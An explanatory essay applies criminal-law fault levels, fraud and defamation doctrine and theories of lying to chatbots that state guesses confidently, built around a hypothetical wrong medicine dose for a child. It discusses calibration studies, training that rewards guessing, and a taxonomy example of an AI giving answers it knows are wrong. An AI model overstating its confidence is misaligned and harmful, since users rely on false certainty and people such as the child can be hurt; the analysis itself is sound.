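# Recklessness and negligence as categories for AI falsehoods under uncertainty

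## Knowing, reckless and negligent conduct, and the confident guess

Criminal law grades fault by state of mind. Someone who knowingly does wrong is more to blame than someone who consciously risks it, who is in turn more to blame than someone who should have noticed the risk but did not. A similar grading might suit large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They sometimes state a falsehood confidently even though internal signals indicated that the answer was doubtful. "Hallucination", the usual word for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, covers both firm errors and wild guesses. Recklessness and negligence, the law's grades of fault for conduct under uncertainty, might distinguish between them.

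In a hypothetical case, a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a feverish four-year-old. By the model's internal measure, its best answer has a 55% chance of being right. The model states a dose in millilitres without saying it is unsure or advising the parent to check the label, and the dose is wrong.

The model had roughly even odds of getting the dose right, but it stated the figure the way people do when they have just looked it up. That is worse than an innocent mistake but not quite a lie, since the model did not have the right dose and state a different one.

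### The four culpability levels

The *Model Penal Code* is the standard American text on grades of fault. The American Law Institute completed it in 1962 as a model statute for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Its culpability provisions have shaped American criminal law more than any other part of the Code, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article on how courts and legislatures use them. The central provision, section 2.02, defines four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The example of a man burning garden rubbish near his neighbour's wooden fence can illustrate them.

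- He acts purposely if burning the fence is his "conscious object". He hates the fence and lights the fire to be rid of it.
- He acts knowingly if he has nothing against the fence but is aware that the fire is "practically certain" to take it, because he has heaped the rubbish against the boards and wants the heap gone today.
- He acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". He sees the wind carrying sparks towards the boards and carries on, since he would like to finish before lunch.
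- He acts negligently if he "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and is not. He never looks up to see which way the wind is blowing.

The burnt fence is a result of what the man does. The Code treats fault separately for each element of an offence, and some elements are circumstances, facts that already hold when the person acts. The falsity of a statement is a circumstance, because the dose is already wrong when the chatbot names it, whereas any harm to the child comes afterwards. To act knowingly about a circumstance, a person must be aware that it exists or, under a supplementary rule, at least aware of a high probability that it does. A human adviser who was 55% sure of the dose would not meet this standard, because he would think his answer more likely right than wrong. Nor would he be hoping that it was false, which is one way of acting purposely about a circumstance.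 The remaining categories are recklessness and negligence.

Both definitions describe the risk in the same words, as "substantial and unjustifiable", and both require a gross deviation from a standard of conduct, that of a law-abiding person for recklessness and of a reasonable person for negligence. They differ in that a reckless person perceives the risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person fails to perceive it. Oregon's version, which the Oregon Department of Justice (2025) reproduces, makes the awareness requirement explicit by adding a verb, so that the reckless person "is aware of and consciously disregards" the risk.

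Where a statute names no culpability level, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a person who never noticed the risk commits no offence unless the legislature has specified negligence. Some theorists doubt that a failure to notice deserves punishment at all. Proof that someone acted knowingly also counts as proof of recklessness and negligence.

Awareness of a risk alone doesn't make a person reckless. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's adaptation of the Code, quotes the original drafters' view that people may create even substantial risks without being reckless if they do so for a proper purpose, such as surgery. So a 45% chance of error doesn't determine whether a speaker was reckless without considering what the speaker gained by taking the risk and what else the speaker could have said.

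English law took longer to require awareness of the risk. In *R v Caldwell* (1981), where a drunk man had set fire to the hotel where he worked, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that someone who had given no thought to an obvious risk could be reckless. Critics objected at once. *Recklessness Redefined* (dated 2009 for its online publication, but much older) read the decision at face value as a return to the idea that "recklessness includes inadvertent negligence". It called the change profoundly regrettable, but accepted that the decision could be read more narrowly.

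The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* in *R v G*, decided in October 2003. Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution* reports that two boys aged 11 and 12 went into the yard behind a shop, lit some newspapers, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the shop and the buildings next to it and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had appreciated any risk of the fire spreading, but the judge, following *Caldwell*, told the jury to consider whether there was an obvious risk. After *R v G*, a defendant is reckless about damage only if he was aware of the risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances as he knew them. The boys were not aware of the risk, so they were not reckless, even if the danger would have been obvious to an adult.

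Under *Caldwell*, the obvious risk of getting a dose wrong by guessing would have been enough for recklessness, and nobody would have needed to look inside the chatbot. Under the Code and *R v G*, one has to ask whether anything in the model amounted to awareness of that risk, which depends in part on what the 55% is.

### Where a flat answer comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. A finished answer is therefore one of a very large number of answers the model could have produced, each with its own probability.

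Many of those answers differ only in wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which are three strings with the same meaning. To measure how a model's probability is spread over meanings, they drew 50 responses to each question, used a second program to group the responses with the same meaning, and counted the responses in each group. The model's confidence in Paris is the share of responses that give Paris as the answer. Other ways of measuring confidence, such as asking the model for a percentage, often give different results, so a figure such as 55% means little without knowing how it was measured.

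This measure explains how the parent could get a flat answer despite the uncertainty. If the same question were asked a hundred times, about 55 replies would name one dose and the other 45 would name various others, though all hundred may be equally flat. The uncertainty shows up as disagreement between the replies, so the parent, who asks once and sees one reply, can't see it.

A model's confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Of the questions where its confidence is 70%, a calibrated model answers 70% correctly. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have learned to predict a large body of text but have had no further training as assistants, are surprisingly well calibrated. Their more than 650 evaluations covered trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, with models from half a billion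 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered straight away.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain good calibration roughly as follows. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some class of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could predict text better by moving a little probability away from its favourite answers, and a long training run is likely to make such an easy improvement. The model can make that correction only if its confidence is in some sense available to it before it begins to write. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument and give partial support for the rest. They also tested it by training small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This suggests that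 a model's doubt can be present before its answer, at least on questions that need no working out, which matters for whether the model can be called aware of that doubt. When models wrote out their reasoning first, they were poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems, and sometimes underconfident. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) likewise describes the good results as confined to short answers, with long chains of dependent reasoning still an open question.

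A dose is a short answer, but the parent is asking a model that a company has trained beyond the base model to follow instructions and converse, a step called post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how post-training affects calibration in six open-weight models whose base versions are also public. They gave both versions multiple-choice exam questions, sorted the answer options into ten bands by the model's confidence, took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was about 0.06 for the base versions and about 0.22 for the post-trained versions in the usual chat format, even though the post-trained versions got somewhat more questions right.

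Most of the loss came from post-training and a smaller part from the chat format. To test the format's effect, the researchers showed each model an identical answer, sometimes as its own earlier reply and sometimes as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by an average of 16 percentage points on the measure that showed the smallest difference. To explain the effect of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to earlier findings that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that training favours giving an answer over saying "I don't know".

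When a chatbot's measure of confidence is miscalibrated, one confident guess can be both reckless and negligent. Suppose the measure gives an answer a 55% chance of being right, but answers with that reading are right only 40% of the time. The measure then shows a 45% risk of error when the true risk is 60%. Recklessness could apply, at most, to the 45% that the measure shows. The remaining 15 percentage points are risk that the model did not register and perhaps should have, which falls under negligence.

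*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that a model which is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination. The paper surveys measurements of discrimination on realistic factual questions and finds scores mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 70 to 85% of the time (chance would be 50%). The 55% in the example is therefore evidence of a risk, but only weak evidence that this particular dose is wrong, and anyone who accuses the model of knowing better has to account for that weakness.

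A sentence's implied confidence is the degree of certainty it conveys to its reader. Sampling tokens does not guarantee that this matches the model's own confidence in the answer. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) proposed comparing the two claim by claim. In its example, a reply states outright that Barack Obama is an American politician, then hedges his birth year, 1961, with "I think" and "but I'm not sure". The reply is faithful if the model's own confidence in the two claims differs in the same way.

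The score from this work runs from 0 to 1. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that 1 means a model's wording matches its confidence exactly, 0.5 means the two are unrelated, and 0 means the model hedges when its confidence is high and asserts when it is low. Yona and colleagues judge that the leading models are still far from faithful, because the models typically sound sure of an answer whatever their internal confidence in it. The researchers attribute this partly to base models learning from authoritative internet prose, in which writers seldom voice doubt.

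They propose using the word "hallucination" only for confident errors. If the chatbot had given the same wrong dose but written "I think it's this many millilitres, but I'm not certain, so check the label", they would call the reply a hypothesis. They call an error an honest mistake if the model was confident internally as well as in its wording. The reply to the parent was neither. It also looks avoidable in principle, since matching the wording to the model's confidence requires information only about the model's own state, not about the right dose.

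### Between misalignment and mistake

One influential AI safety taxonomy sorts harmful outputs mainly by what the system knew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from very capable AI, divides the risks into four areas: misuse by a human, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks that no single agent causes. In misalignment, the system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". In an example close to the chatbot's case, a system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, "but the AI knows the answers are actually incorrect". In a mistake, the developer did not want the harm either, but the system "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences". For instance, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because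 it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

On an ordinary reading of "know", the wrong dose is a mistake, because the model's best estimate was that the dose was right. But comparing it with the power line case makes that label awkward. Unlike the grid agent, the chatbot had a sign of trouble by its own measure, and the parent would have acted differently on seeing it.

Shah and colleagues openly replace the ordinary reading with a very expansive notion of knowledge, which they define through what they call intrinsic reasons. A harmful output counts as misaligned if it has a cause that the designers would not endorse and that the system could in principle predict, so the cause must lie in the system or its training. The system need not be able to state the cause, as long as researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the model's internal activations,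 to detect it. By their analogy, a person's unconscious biases would count as well. The definition excludes harm that depends on facts the system never had, as when the system jokes with a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral.

By that test, the example's one short sentence contains two kinds of failure, an overstatement and a wrong dose. The doubt was inside the model, and so, probably, was a learned habit of answering flatly however strong the doubt. The overstatement therefore has an intrinsic reason that no designer would endorse, and it counts as misalignment. The wrong dose need not count as misalignment, because the correct dose may not be stored anywhere in the model. In that case, a probe could detect that the model was unsure of its answer, but nothing inside the model would indicate that the answer was false, so the wrong dose looks like a mistake.

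The expansive notion of knowing also merges categories that criminal law keeps separate. It would count three different systems as "knowing": one that has the right answer and states another, one that registers a risk and ignores it, and one with a bias that only a probe could find. Under the Model Penal Code, the first would be acting knowingly, the second recklessly, and the third, which lacks any awareness of the bias, negligently at most.

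Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the remedies that suit them, not by fault, and they state that their areas overlap and leave gaps. But their remedies don't suit the confident guess well either. They set mistakes aside as a lesser source of severe harm, to be reduced by ordinary testing, careful deployment and, above all, more capable systems. A more capable model would get more doses right, but it could still state its remaining guesses just as flatly. Yona and colleagues argue that accuracy gains on plain factual questions have come mostly from models storing more facts, and much less from models getting better at detecting the limits of what they have stored.

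## Claiming more certainty than one has, in law and in ethics

When someone makes a statement recklessly, the relevant risk is that the statement is untrue. The U.S. Supreme Court took this approach in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about the False Claims Act, which makes people liable for submitting false claims for payment to the federal government. Under the Act, someone shows "reckless disregard" if he is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that his claim is false and submits it anyway. The test depends on what he thought when he submitted the claim, not what he may have thought later.

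This is almost the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, but the court took its approach from the older law of fraud, as ALI's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* (2023) explains. Fraud, negligence, defamation and perjury all have rules for speakers who are unsure. Few of those rules would directly govern a parent's complaint about a wrong dose, but each contains a test that can be applied to it. Suppose that a human adviser stated the dose without qualification while 55% sure of it. The adviser in this example is human because whether a model has doubts at all is a separate question.

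### Fraud and honest belief

The leading English case on fraud is *Derry v Peek* (1889). In 1883 the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus saying the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. In fact, its Act of Parliament allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. Peek sued the directors for deceit. The Court of Appeal held them liable because they had no reasonable ground for believing what they wrote, but the House of Lords reversed.

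Lord Herschell, who gave the main judgment, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, "without belief in its truth", or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He regarded such recklessness as one way of lacking belief, since a person who doesn't care whether his words are true can't really believe them. A speaker did not commit fraud if he honestly believed his statement, however carelessly he had formed that belief. Poor grounds for the belief could be evidence that he never held it, but were not in themselves fraud. The directors won because the trial judge had found them truthful.

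Herschell also explained why a person can commit fraud without knowing that his statement is false. Listeners assume that a speaker at least believes what he tells them. Herschell quoted an earlier judge, who said that the speaker "takes upon himself to warrant his own belief". Someone who makes a flat statement about a tramway is therefore also claiming to believe it, and that claim can be false even when he has no idea whether the statement is true.

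It is unclear whether Herschell would say the adviser believed his answer. Herschell treated belief as something a person either has or lacks, and did not say how much confidence it takes. An adviser who is 55% sure thinks his answer more likely right than wrong, which might be enough. But Herschell also concluded that a speaker who is conscious of not knowing whether his assertion is true has no belief in it, and that description fits the adviser fairly well.

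Herschell reached his decision "with some reluctance". He thought people who invite the public to invest have a moral duty to check their statements. He also thought there was much to be said for making this a legal duty, but that Parliament should be the one to do it. LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek* reports that Parliament soon passed the Directors Liability Act 1890 to fill the gap, and describes the case as still good law in March 2026.

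### Confidence stated or implied

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* summarises American judge-made law on civil wrongs. It isn't a statute, but courts often adopt its rules. The Institute is gradually replacing it with the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which includes a volume on economic harm.

Under section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes that the facts are otherwise. It is also fraudulent if he lacks "the confidence in the accuracy of his representation that he states or implies", or if he knows that he lacks the basis he claims, for instance if he says he has read a report that he has never opened.

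The clause about confidence avoids the difficulty in *Derry* of deciding whether 55% amounts to belief. It compares the speaker's confidence with the confidence his wording implies. The adviser was 55% sure but sounded close to certain, and that gap is enough to make his state of mind fraudulent, even if he thought the dose was probably right. A plaintiff would also have to prove the other parts of the claim, including that the speaker meant someone to rely on the statement and that someone justifiably did.

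Under the Restatement's official comment, a speaker who presents something as known commits fraud if he is conscious that he merely believes it and recognises "a chance, more or less great" that he is wrong. Read literally, this would cover a speaker who was 98% sure. In practice, its reach depends on how much certainty an unqualified statement implies. "The shop shuts at six" hardly implies certainty, and most listeners would forgive a speaker who was only fairly sure. Giving a dose in millilitres to someone about to measure it out for a child implies much more.

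In an opinion posted on the website Syfert, an American court held that someone who presents a mere belief as knowledge "misrepresents a fact", even if he holds the belief sincerely. The defendants had allegedly said outright that a company was making money. The court thought the plaintiff would probably not have relied on them if they had said "We are informed and believe" that it was.

In *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), the Nebraska Supreme Court considered the intention of a speaker who claims more certainty than they have. A prospective buyer asked a homeowner whether she had ever had water elsewhere in the basement, and she replied, "Absolutely not." About a month after he moved in, spring rain flooded the basement, and behind the panelling he found wooden studs that had rotted over years. The owner admitted concealing earlier leaks but said she believed they had been fixed.

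The jury found for the owner, but the trial judge had told them to look for an intent to deceive as well as knowledge or recklessness. Chief Justice Krivosha held that this was a mistake and ordered a new trial. He quoted a standard textbook, *Prosser and Keeton on the Law of Torts*, on the speaker who states something as fact while aware that he doesn't know it. That speaker intends to deceive, but about "the extent of his information" more than about the fact itself. The adviser does the same, because he may sincerely hope that the dose is right but misrepresents how much he knows.

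Krivosha said a buyer could also recover if no reasonable person in the seller's position could have honestly believed the statement. This went further than the House of Lords in *Derry*, which treated unreasonableness only as evidence that the speaker lacked an honest belief.

### Careless information

Under section 552 of the Restatement, a person who supplies false information in the course of business is liable if he fails to use reasonable care or competence "in obtaining or communicating information", even if he honestly believes the information is true. vLex's *Negligent Misrepresentation* quotes the rule as Arizona applies it, and Tennessee Courts also name section 552 as their standard.

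The adviser could fail in obtaining the information, by not looking up the dose, or in communicating it, by not telling the parent that he wasn't sure. The rule doesn't require him to have noticed his doubt, so it would also apply to an adviser who was certain of a dose he had misremembered.

But section 552 covers only financial loss from information given to guide people in business transactions. Harvard's *Economic Harm* describes a typical claim, in which an investor said it had relied on an auditor's report before buying shares in a company that later filed for bankruptcy. The auditor won in the lower court. A child's injury falls outside section 552, but section 311 of the same Restatement covers physical harm from negligently given information. It too includes carelessness in how the speaker communicates.

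### Serious doubts

In American defamation law, a public official who sues over a false statement must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Despite its name, the test does not concern ill will. The leading case on reckless disregard is the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968).

In 1962 Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read on television a union member's sworn answers to questions St. Amant had asked him. One answer falsely implied that a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, had taken money from a union boss. St. Amant knew nothing about Thompson's activities himself and hadn't checked the story with others in the union office who might have known. The Louisiana Supreme Court thought this reckless and upheld an award of $5,000.

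The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a plaintiff must show that the speaker "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the statement's truth. Showing that a reasonably prudent person would not have published it, or would have investigated first, is not enough to prove recklessness. There was no evidence that St. Amant had doubted his source. He had known the source for months and said he had verified some of the source's other information. The court admitted that its test might be said to put "a premium on ignorance", since a publisher who never asks is less likely to have doubts. It accepted this drawback because a stricter rule would deter people from criticising officials. Justice Fortas, dissenting, thought that St. Amant had a duty to check an accusation of crime before broadcasting it.

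A speaker can't escape liability just by testifying that he believed the story. A jury is unlikely to believe him if he invented it, or if it came entirely from an unverified anonymous telephone call.

The opinion describes the necessary doubt in two ways, which lead to different results in the adviser's case. It refers to "serious doubts", and it also quotes an earlier case that required a "high degree of awareness" of probable falsity. An adviser who sees a 45% chance that a dose is wrong surely has serious doubts about it, but he still thinks it is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. He is therefore reckless under the first description but not the second. Plaintiffs now also invoke the actual malice standard in defamation suits against AI companies, so the choice of wording could matter there.

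### Unqualified statements under oath

California's perjury law contains the harshest of these rules. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*) treats an "unqualified statement" of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement of something one knows to be false. The adviser didn't know the dose and didn't qualify his statement, so the section would treat him as if he knew the dose was wrong. In the Model Penal Code's terms, this would raise his mental state from recklessness to knowledge.

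The rule applies narrowly, because perjury under section 118, as Code Publishing gives it, requires a statement made wilfully, under oath or penalty of perjury, on a matter of importance to the case. In *People v. Bass*, a California appeal from 1959, a witness argued that he had relied on a prescription form and had not knowingly sworn to anything false. The court upheld his conviction, saying that he had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true.

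Courts have good reason to be stricter with witnesses than with other speakers, because a witness has promised to tell the truth and a tribunal may take away someone's liberty because of what he says. Although a chatbot has taken no oath, section 125 shows that a legal system can treat overclaiming as seriously as lying, and that a speaker can avoid the rule just by qualifying his statement.

The table gives the result of each test for the adviser who is 55% sure. The last column shows what changes if he gives the same dose but adds that he isn't certain and that the parent should check the label.

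| Rule | Speaker's fault | Dose stated flatly | Dose stated with the caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Derry v Peek* | No honest belief in the statement | Unclear: fraud if 55% is too little for belief | No fraud, since he claims no more belief than he has |
| Restatement, section 526 | Less confidence than he states or implies | Fraudulent state of mind | No fraud |
| Restatement, section 552 | Lack of care in obtaining or communicating information | Probably careless, but a child's injury is not covered | Careful in communicating, perhaps careless in not looking it up |
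| *St. Amant* | Serious doubts about the truth | Probably reckless, unless he must think it probably false | The doubts remain, but he no longer asserts the dose outright |
| California, section 125 | Unqualified statement of what he does not know | Equivalent to a knowing falsehood, if under oath | Outside the rule |

### Lying when half sure

Philosophers who write about lying have usually assumed that people either believe something or don't. On the traditional definition, a liar asserts what he believes to be false. The adviser doesn't believe that what he says about the dose is false, so his 45% doubt doesn't make him a liar.

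Neri Marsili's "Lying as a Scalar Phenomenon" (2014) treats insincerity as a matter of degree. On his account, a speaker can lie without being certain that a statement is false, as long as he thinks it more likely false than true. An adviser who is 55% confident that his statement is true therefore isn't lying, though he is close to the threshold.

This threshold has an odd consequence for questions with many possible answers. Suppose the adviser's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, with the remaining 70% spread over a dozen other doses. He thinks the guess is more likely false than true, so by Marsili's condition he lies if he states it flatly, even though it is the best answer he has. A language model asked for an obscure date or an exact quantity may often be in this position. The threshold also treats a 51% guess and a 49% guess differently, although they expose the parent to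 nearly the same risk.

In "Lying, Risk and Accuracy" (2017), Sam Fox Krauss argues that liars impose a risk of error on the people they address. The more confident a liar is that his statement is false, the greater the risk he thinks he is imposing and the more he is to blame. Krauss therefore replaces the requirement that a liar believe his statement is false with one about accuracy. A speaker lies only if he expects that trusting him will leave the listener with a less accurate view of the matter than before.

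Suppose the penalty for a belief is the square of its distance from the truth, so that complete confidence in a dose has a penalty of 1 if the dose is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the parent trusts the flat answer completely, the adviser expects a penalty of 0.45, because he thinks there is a 45% chance that the dose is wrong. If the parent had already thought that dose 30% likely to be right, the expected penalty without the answer would have been 0.31, so the flat answer makes things worse. If the parent had thought it only 5% likely, the expected penalty would have been about 0.50, so the flat answer is an improvement. By this measure, the flat answer helps only if the parent had thought the dose less than 10% likely to be right.

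So the adviser can say the same words with the same doubt to two parents and meet Krauss's condition for lying with only one of them. An honest "about 55%" would have had a lower expected penalty in both cases, about 0.25. Matthew Benton objected in "Lying, Accuracy, and Credence" (2018) that Krauss's condition fails to distinguish lies from cases of telling the truth. This is less of a problem for Section 526, because the listener's prior belief does not affect whether the speaker overstated his confidence.

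Neither account clearly classifies an unqualified answer as a lie when the adviser is 55% confident in it, but the law of fraud can condemn that answer without calling it a lie. It seems better to keep "lie" for speakers who think they are saying something false, and to describe the adviser's fault as overclaiming.

### Indifference and disregard

A speaker may also not care whether he is right. Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, and it may turn out to be true.

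Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in "ChatGPT is Bullshit" (2024). They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system tries to perceive the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, the model is designed to produce text that reads like human writing, and it generates true and false sentences by the same process. They distinguish soft bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and that whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it can be said to have intentions.

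Sarah Fisher argues in "Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential" (2024) that models can bullshit, meaning they can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that they need not do so if they have suitable guardrails. On her view, the charge has to be made against particular systems, based on how each one works.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, proposes a measure of indifference to truth. The researchers compare a model's internal confidence in a set of statements with what it claims about them. Their index is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two. A model that always claims what it believes scores near 0, and so does one that always claims the opposite, because its claims also depend on its beliefs. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1. Liang and colleagues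 found that training on human ratings of answers raised the index.

Indifference and recklessness are easily confused, partly because the law of fraud uses "reckless" for both. In *Derry*, a reckless speaker was one who didn't care whether his statement was true. In the English defamation case *Horrocks v Lowe*, Lord Diplock similarly described a reckless publisher as one who publishes "without considering or caring" whether his words are true. The passage, which Alexi reproduces, distinguishes such indifference from forming a positive belief carelessly or irrationally. Under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, recklessness requires awareness of the risk. An indifferent speaker may have no particular doubt to disregard, because he has never considered whether he might be wrong.

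Which of these the chatbot resembles depends on what its 55% measures. If the 55% only reflects which words tend to follow others, and nothing in the model represents the dose as right or wrong, then Hicks and colleagues describe the chatbot better. In that case, the model had no doubt to disregard, and it produced its unqualified answer without regard to truth.

If the 55% is an internal state that varies with how likely the answer is to be wrong, the model looks more like a reckless speaker. The calibration results of Nakkiran and colleagues support this reading, at least for short answers from base models, because confidence that matches accuracy is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. Hicks and colleagues could reply that the match is a by-product of predicting text, much of which happens to be true, and that a model can track the truth without caring about it, as a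 thermometer tracks temperature.

The reply has some force against any claim that the model cares about truth, but recklessness doesn't require caring. A driver who has seen the people on the pavement can be reckless even if he doesn't care about them at all. Recklessness does require awareness of the specific risk, and a state in the model that merely tracks the risk may not amount to awareness.

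The chatbot's confidence may also affect which dose it chooses but hardly affect its wording. Such a model isn't indifferent to which dose is right, but it is close to indifferent to how sure it sounds. Under section 526, indifference to how sure it sounds is enough for a wrong whenever it produces a gap between confidence and wording, provided that the model can be said to have confidence at all.

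## When a guess is an unjustifiable risk

Whether the risk of a wrong answer is substantial and unjustifiable, and whether ignoring it is a gross deviation, depends on the stakes as well as the odds. An adviser who knows that his answer has a 45% chance of being wrong isn't reckless just for giving it. Doctors, weather forecasters and people asked for directions all speak while unsure, and few listeners would want them to wait for certainty.

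### How much risk is too much

The law doesn't set a percentage for the risks a person may not ignore, and the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary says it is impossible to define them precisely. One reason, given by Ashton (2021) in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, is that a 1 in 200 chance of a broken window is quite different from a 1 in 200 chance of a death. Any fixed percentage would be far too strict for the window or far too lax for the death. So even a very small probability can be a substantial risk if the harm is grave.

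The value of the conduct matters too. On one view, reported in a text on recklessness from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, any risk above a "bare logical possibility" is substantial if the conduct has no redeeming social value. "Substantial" and "unjustifiable" are then hardly separate tests, since a risk can count as substantial partly because nothing justifies it. Other Australian authorities are more cautious.

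In the parent's case, too much medicine could seriously injure a four-year-old. A quick answer has little value if the bottle is in the next room with the dose printed on it. It would be more useful to someone with no label and nobody to call.

A guess is also easier to justify when the user asked for one. Someone who asks roughly when a church was built, and adds that a guess is fine, has accepted that the answer may be wrong and will probably treat it as uncertain. A parent asking about a child's medicine could also say that a guess at the dose is fine, but the child who takes it hasn't accepted the risk.

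Finally, the adviser could have reduced the risk with one sentence telling the parent to check the label. A surgeon can't do the same, because warning the patient doesn't make the operation safer. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a poor substitute, since it appears with near-certain answers and guesses alike.

### A threshold for answering

A simple formula combines most of these considerations. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *B* the benefit of a true answer and *H* the harm of a false one, and count saying nothing as zero. The expected value of a flat answer is

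*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

which is positive only if *p* is greater than the threshold

*t* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the harm is as large as the benefit, *t* is 0.5. If it is three times as large, *t* is 0.75. At 199 times, *t* is 0.995, so a 0.5% chance of error is at the limit. If the answer has no value, *B* is zero and *t* is 1, so any chance of error is unacceptable, much as in the Australian view of worthless conduct.

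Ashton adds that tiny risks accumulate when a machine takes them repeatedly. A system that gives a thousand answers, each with a 0.5% chance of error, is more than 99% likely to get at least one wrong. This doesn't change the threshold, because the benefits accumulate too, but it makes some harm almost certain.

Counting silence as zero is a simplification. If delay would do harm *D*, the threshold falls to (*H* − *D*) / (*H* + *B*). With *H* at 3, *B* at 1 and *D* at 1, it falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

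*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same rule for marking tests of language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the formula above with *B* set to 1. The instructions for each question would state *t*, so that the model can work out whether a guess is worthwhile.

If the marking counts only accuracy, the dose with a 55% chance of being right has an expected score of +0.55. At *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the expected score is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and the expected score is 0.55 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.80. At *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 and the expected score is −3.50.

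A threshold of 0.75 treats a wrong dose as only three times as bad as a right dose is good. That seems lenient for a young child, but the unqualified answer still falls below it.

The adviser could also give the dose with a caveat. To illustrate how this option compares, suppose the caveat leads nine parents in ten to check the label, which cuts the average harm of a wrong dose from 3 to 0.3. Suppose also that the trouble of checking reduces the value of a right dose from 1 to 0.8.

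| Reply | Score if the dose is right | Score if the dose is wrong | Expected score at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose stated flatly | +1 | −3 | −0.80 |
| Dose with a caveat | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.305 |
| No dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the dose with a caveat is better than silence when the dose has more than about a 27% chance of being right, and better than giving it without one until that chance reaches about 93%. A caveat with little downside therefore raises the threshold for answering without one from 75% to about 93%. An adviser who was 85% sure and gave no caveat would meet the original threshold, but adding the caveat would have been better.

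### Marking schemes that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues use the scoring rule to explain why models guess, comparing a model to a student who faces a hard exam question. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining, even a dose with only a 5% chance of being right.

In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Adam Kalai and his colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They argue that guessing persists, even though other parts of training reduce it, because developers choose their data and training methods with such scores in mind. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts,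 all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding more tests for hallucination wouldn't help much if the main tests still reward guessing. It proposes penalizing wrong answers in the main tests and stating the penalty in the question. To do well at every stated penalty, a model has to guess when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high.

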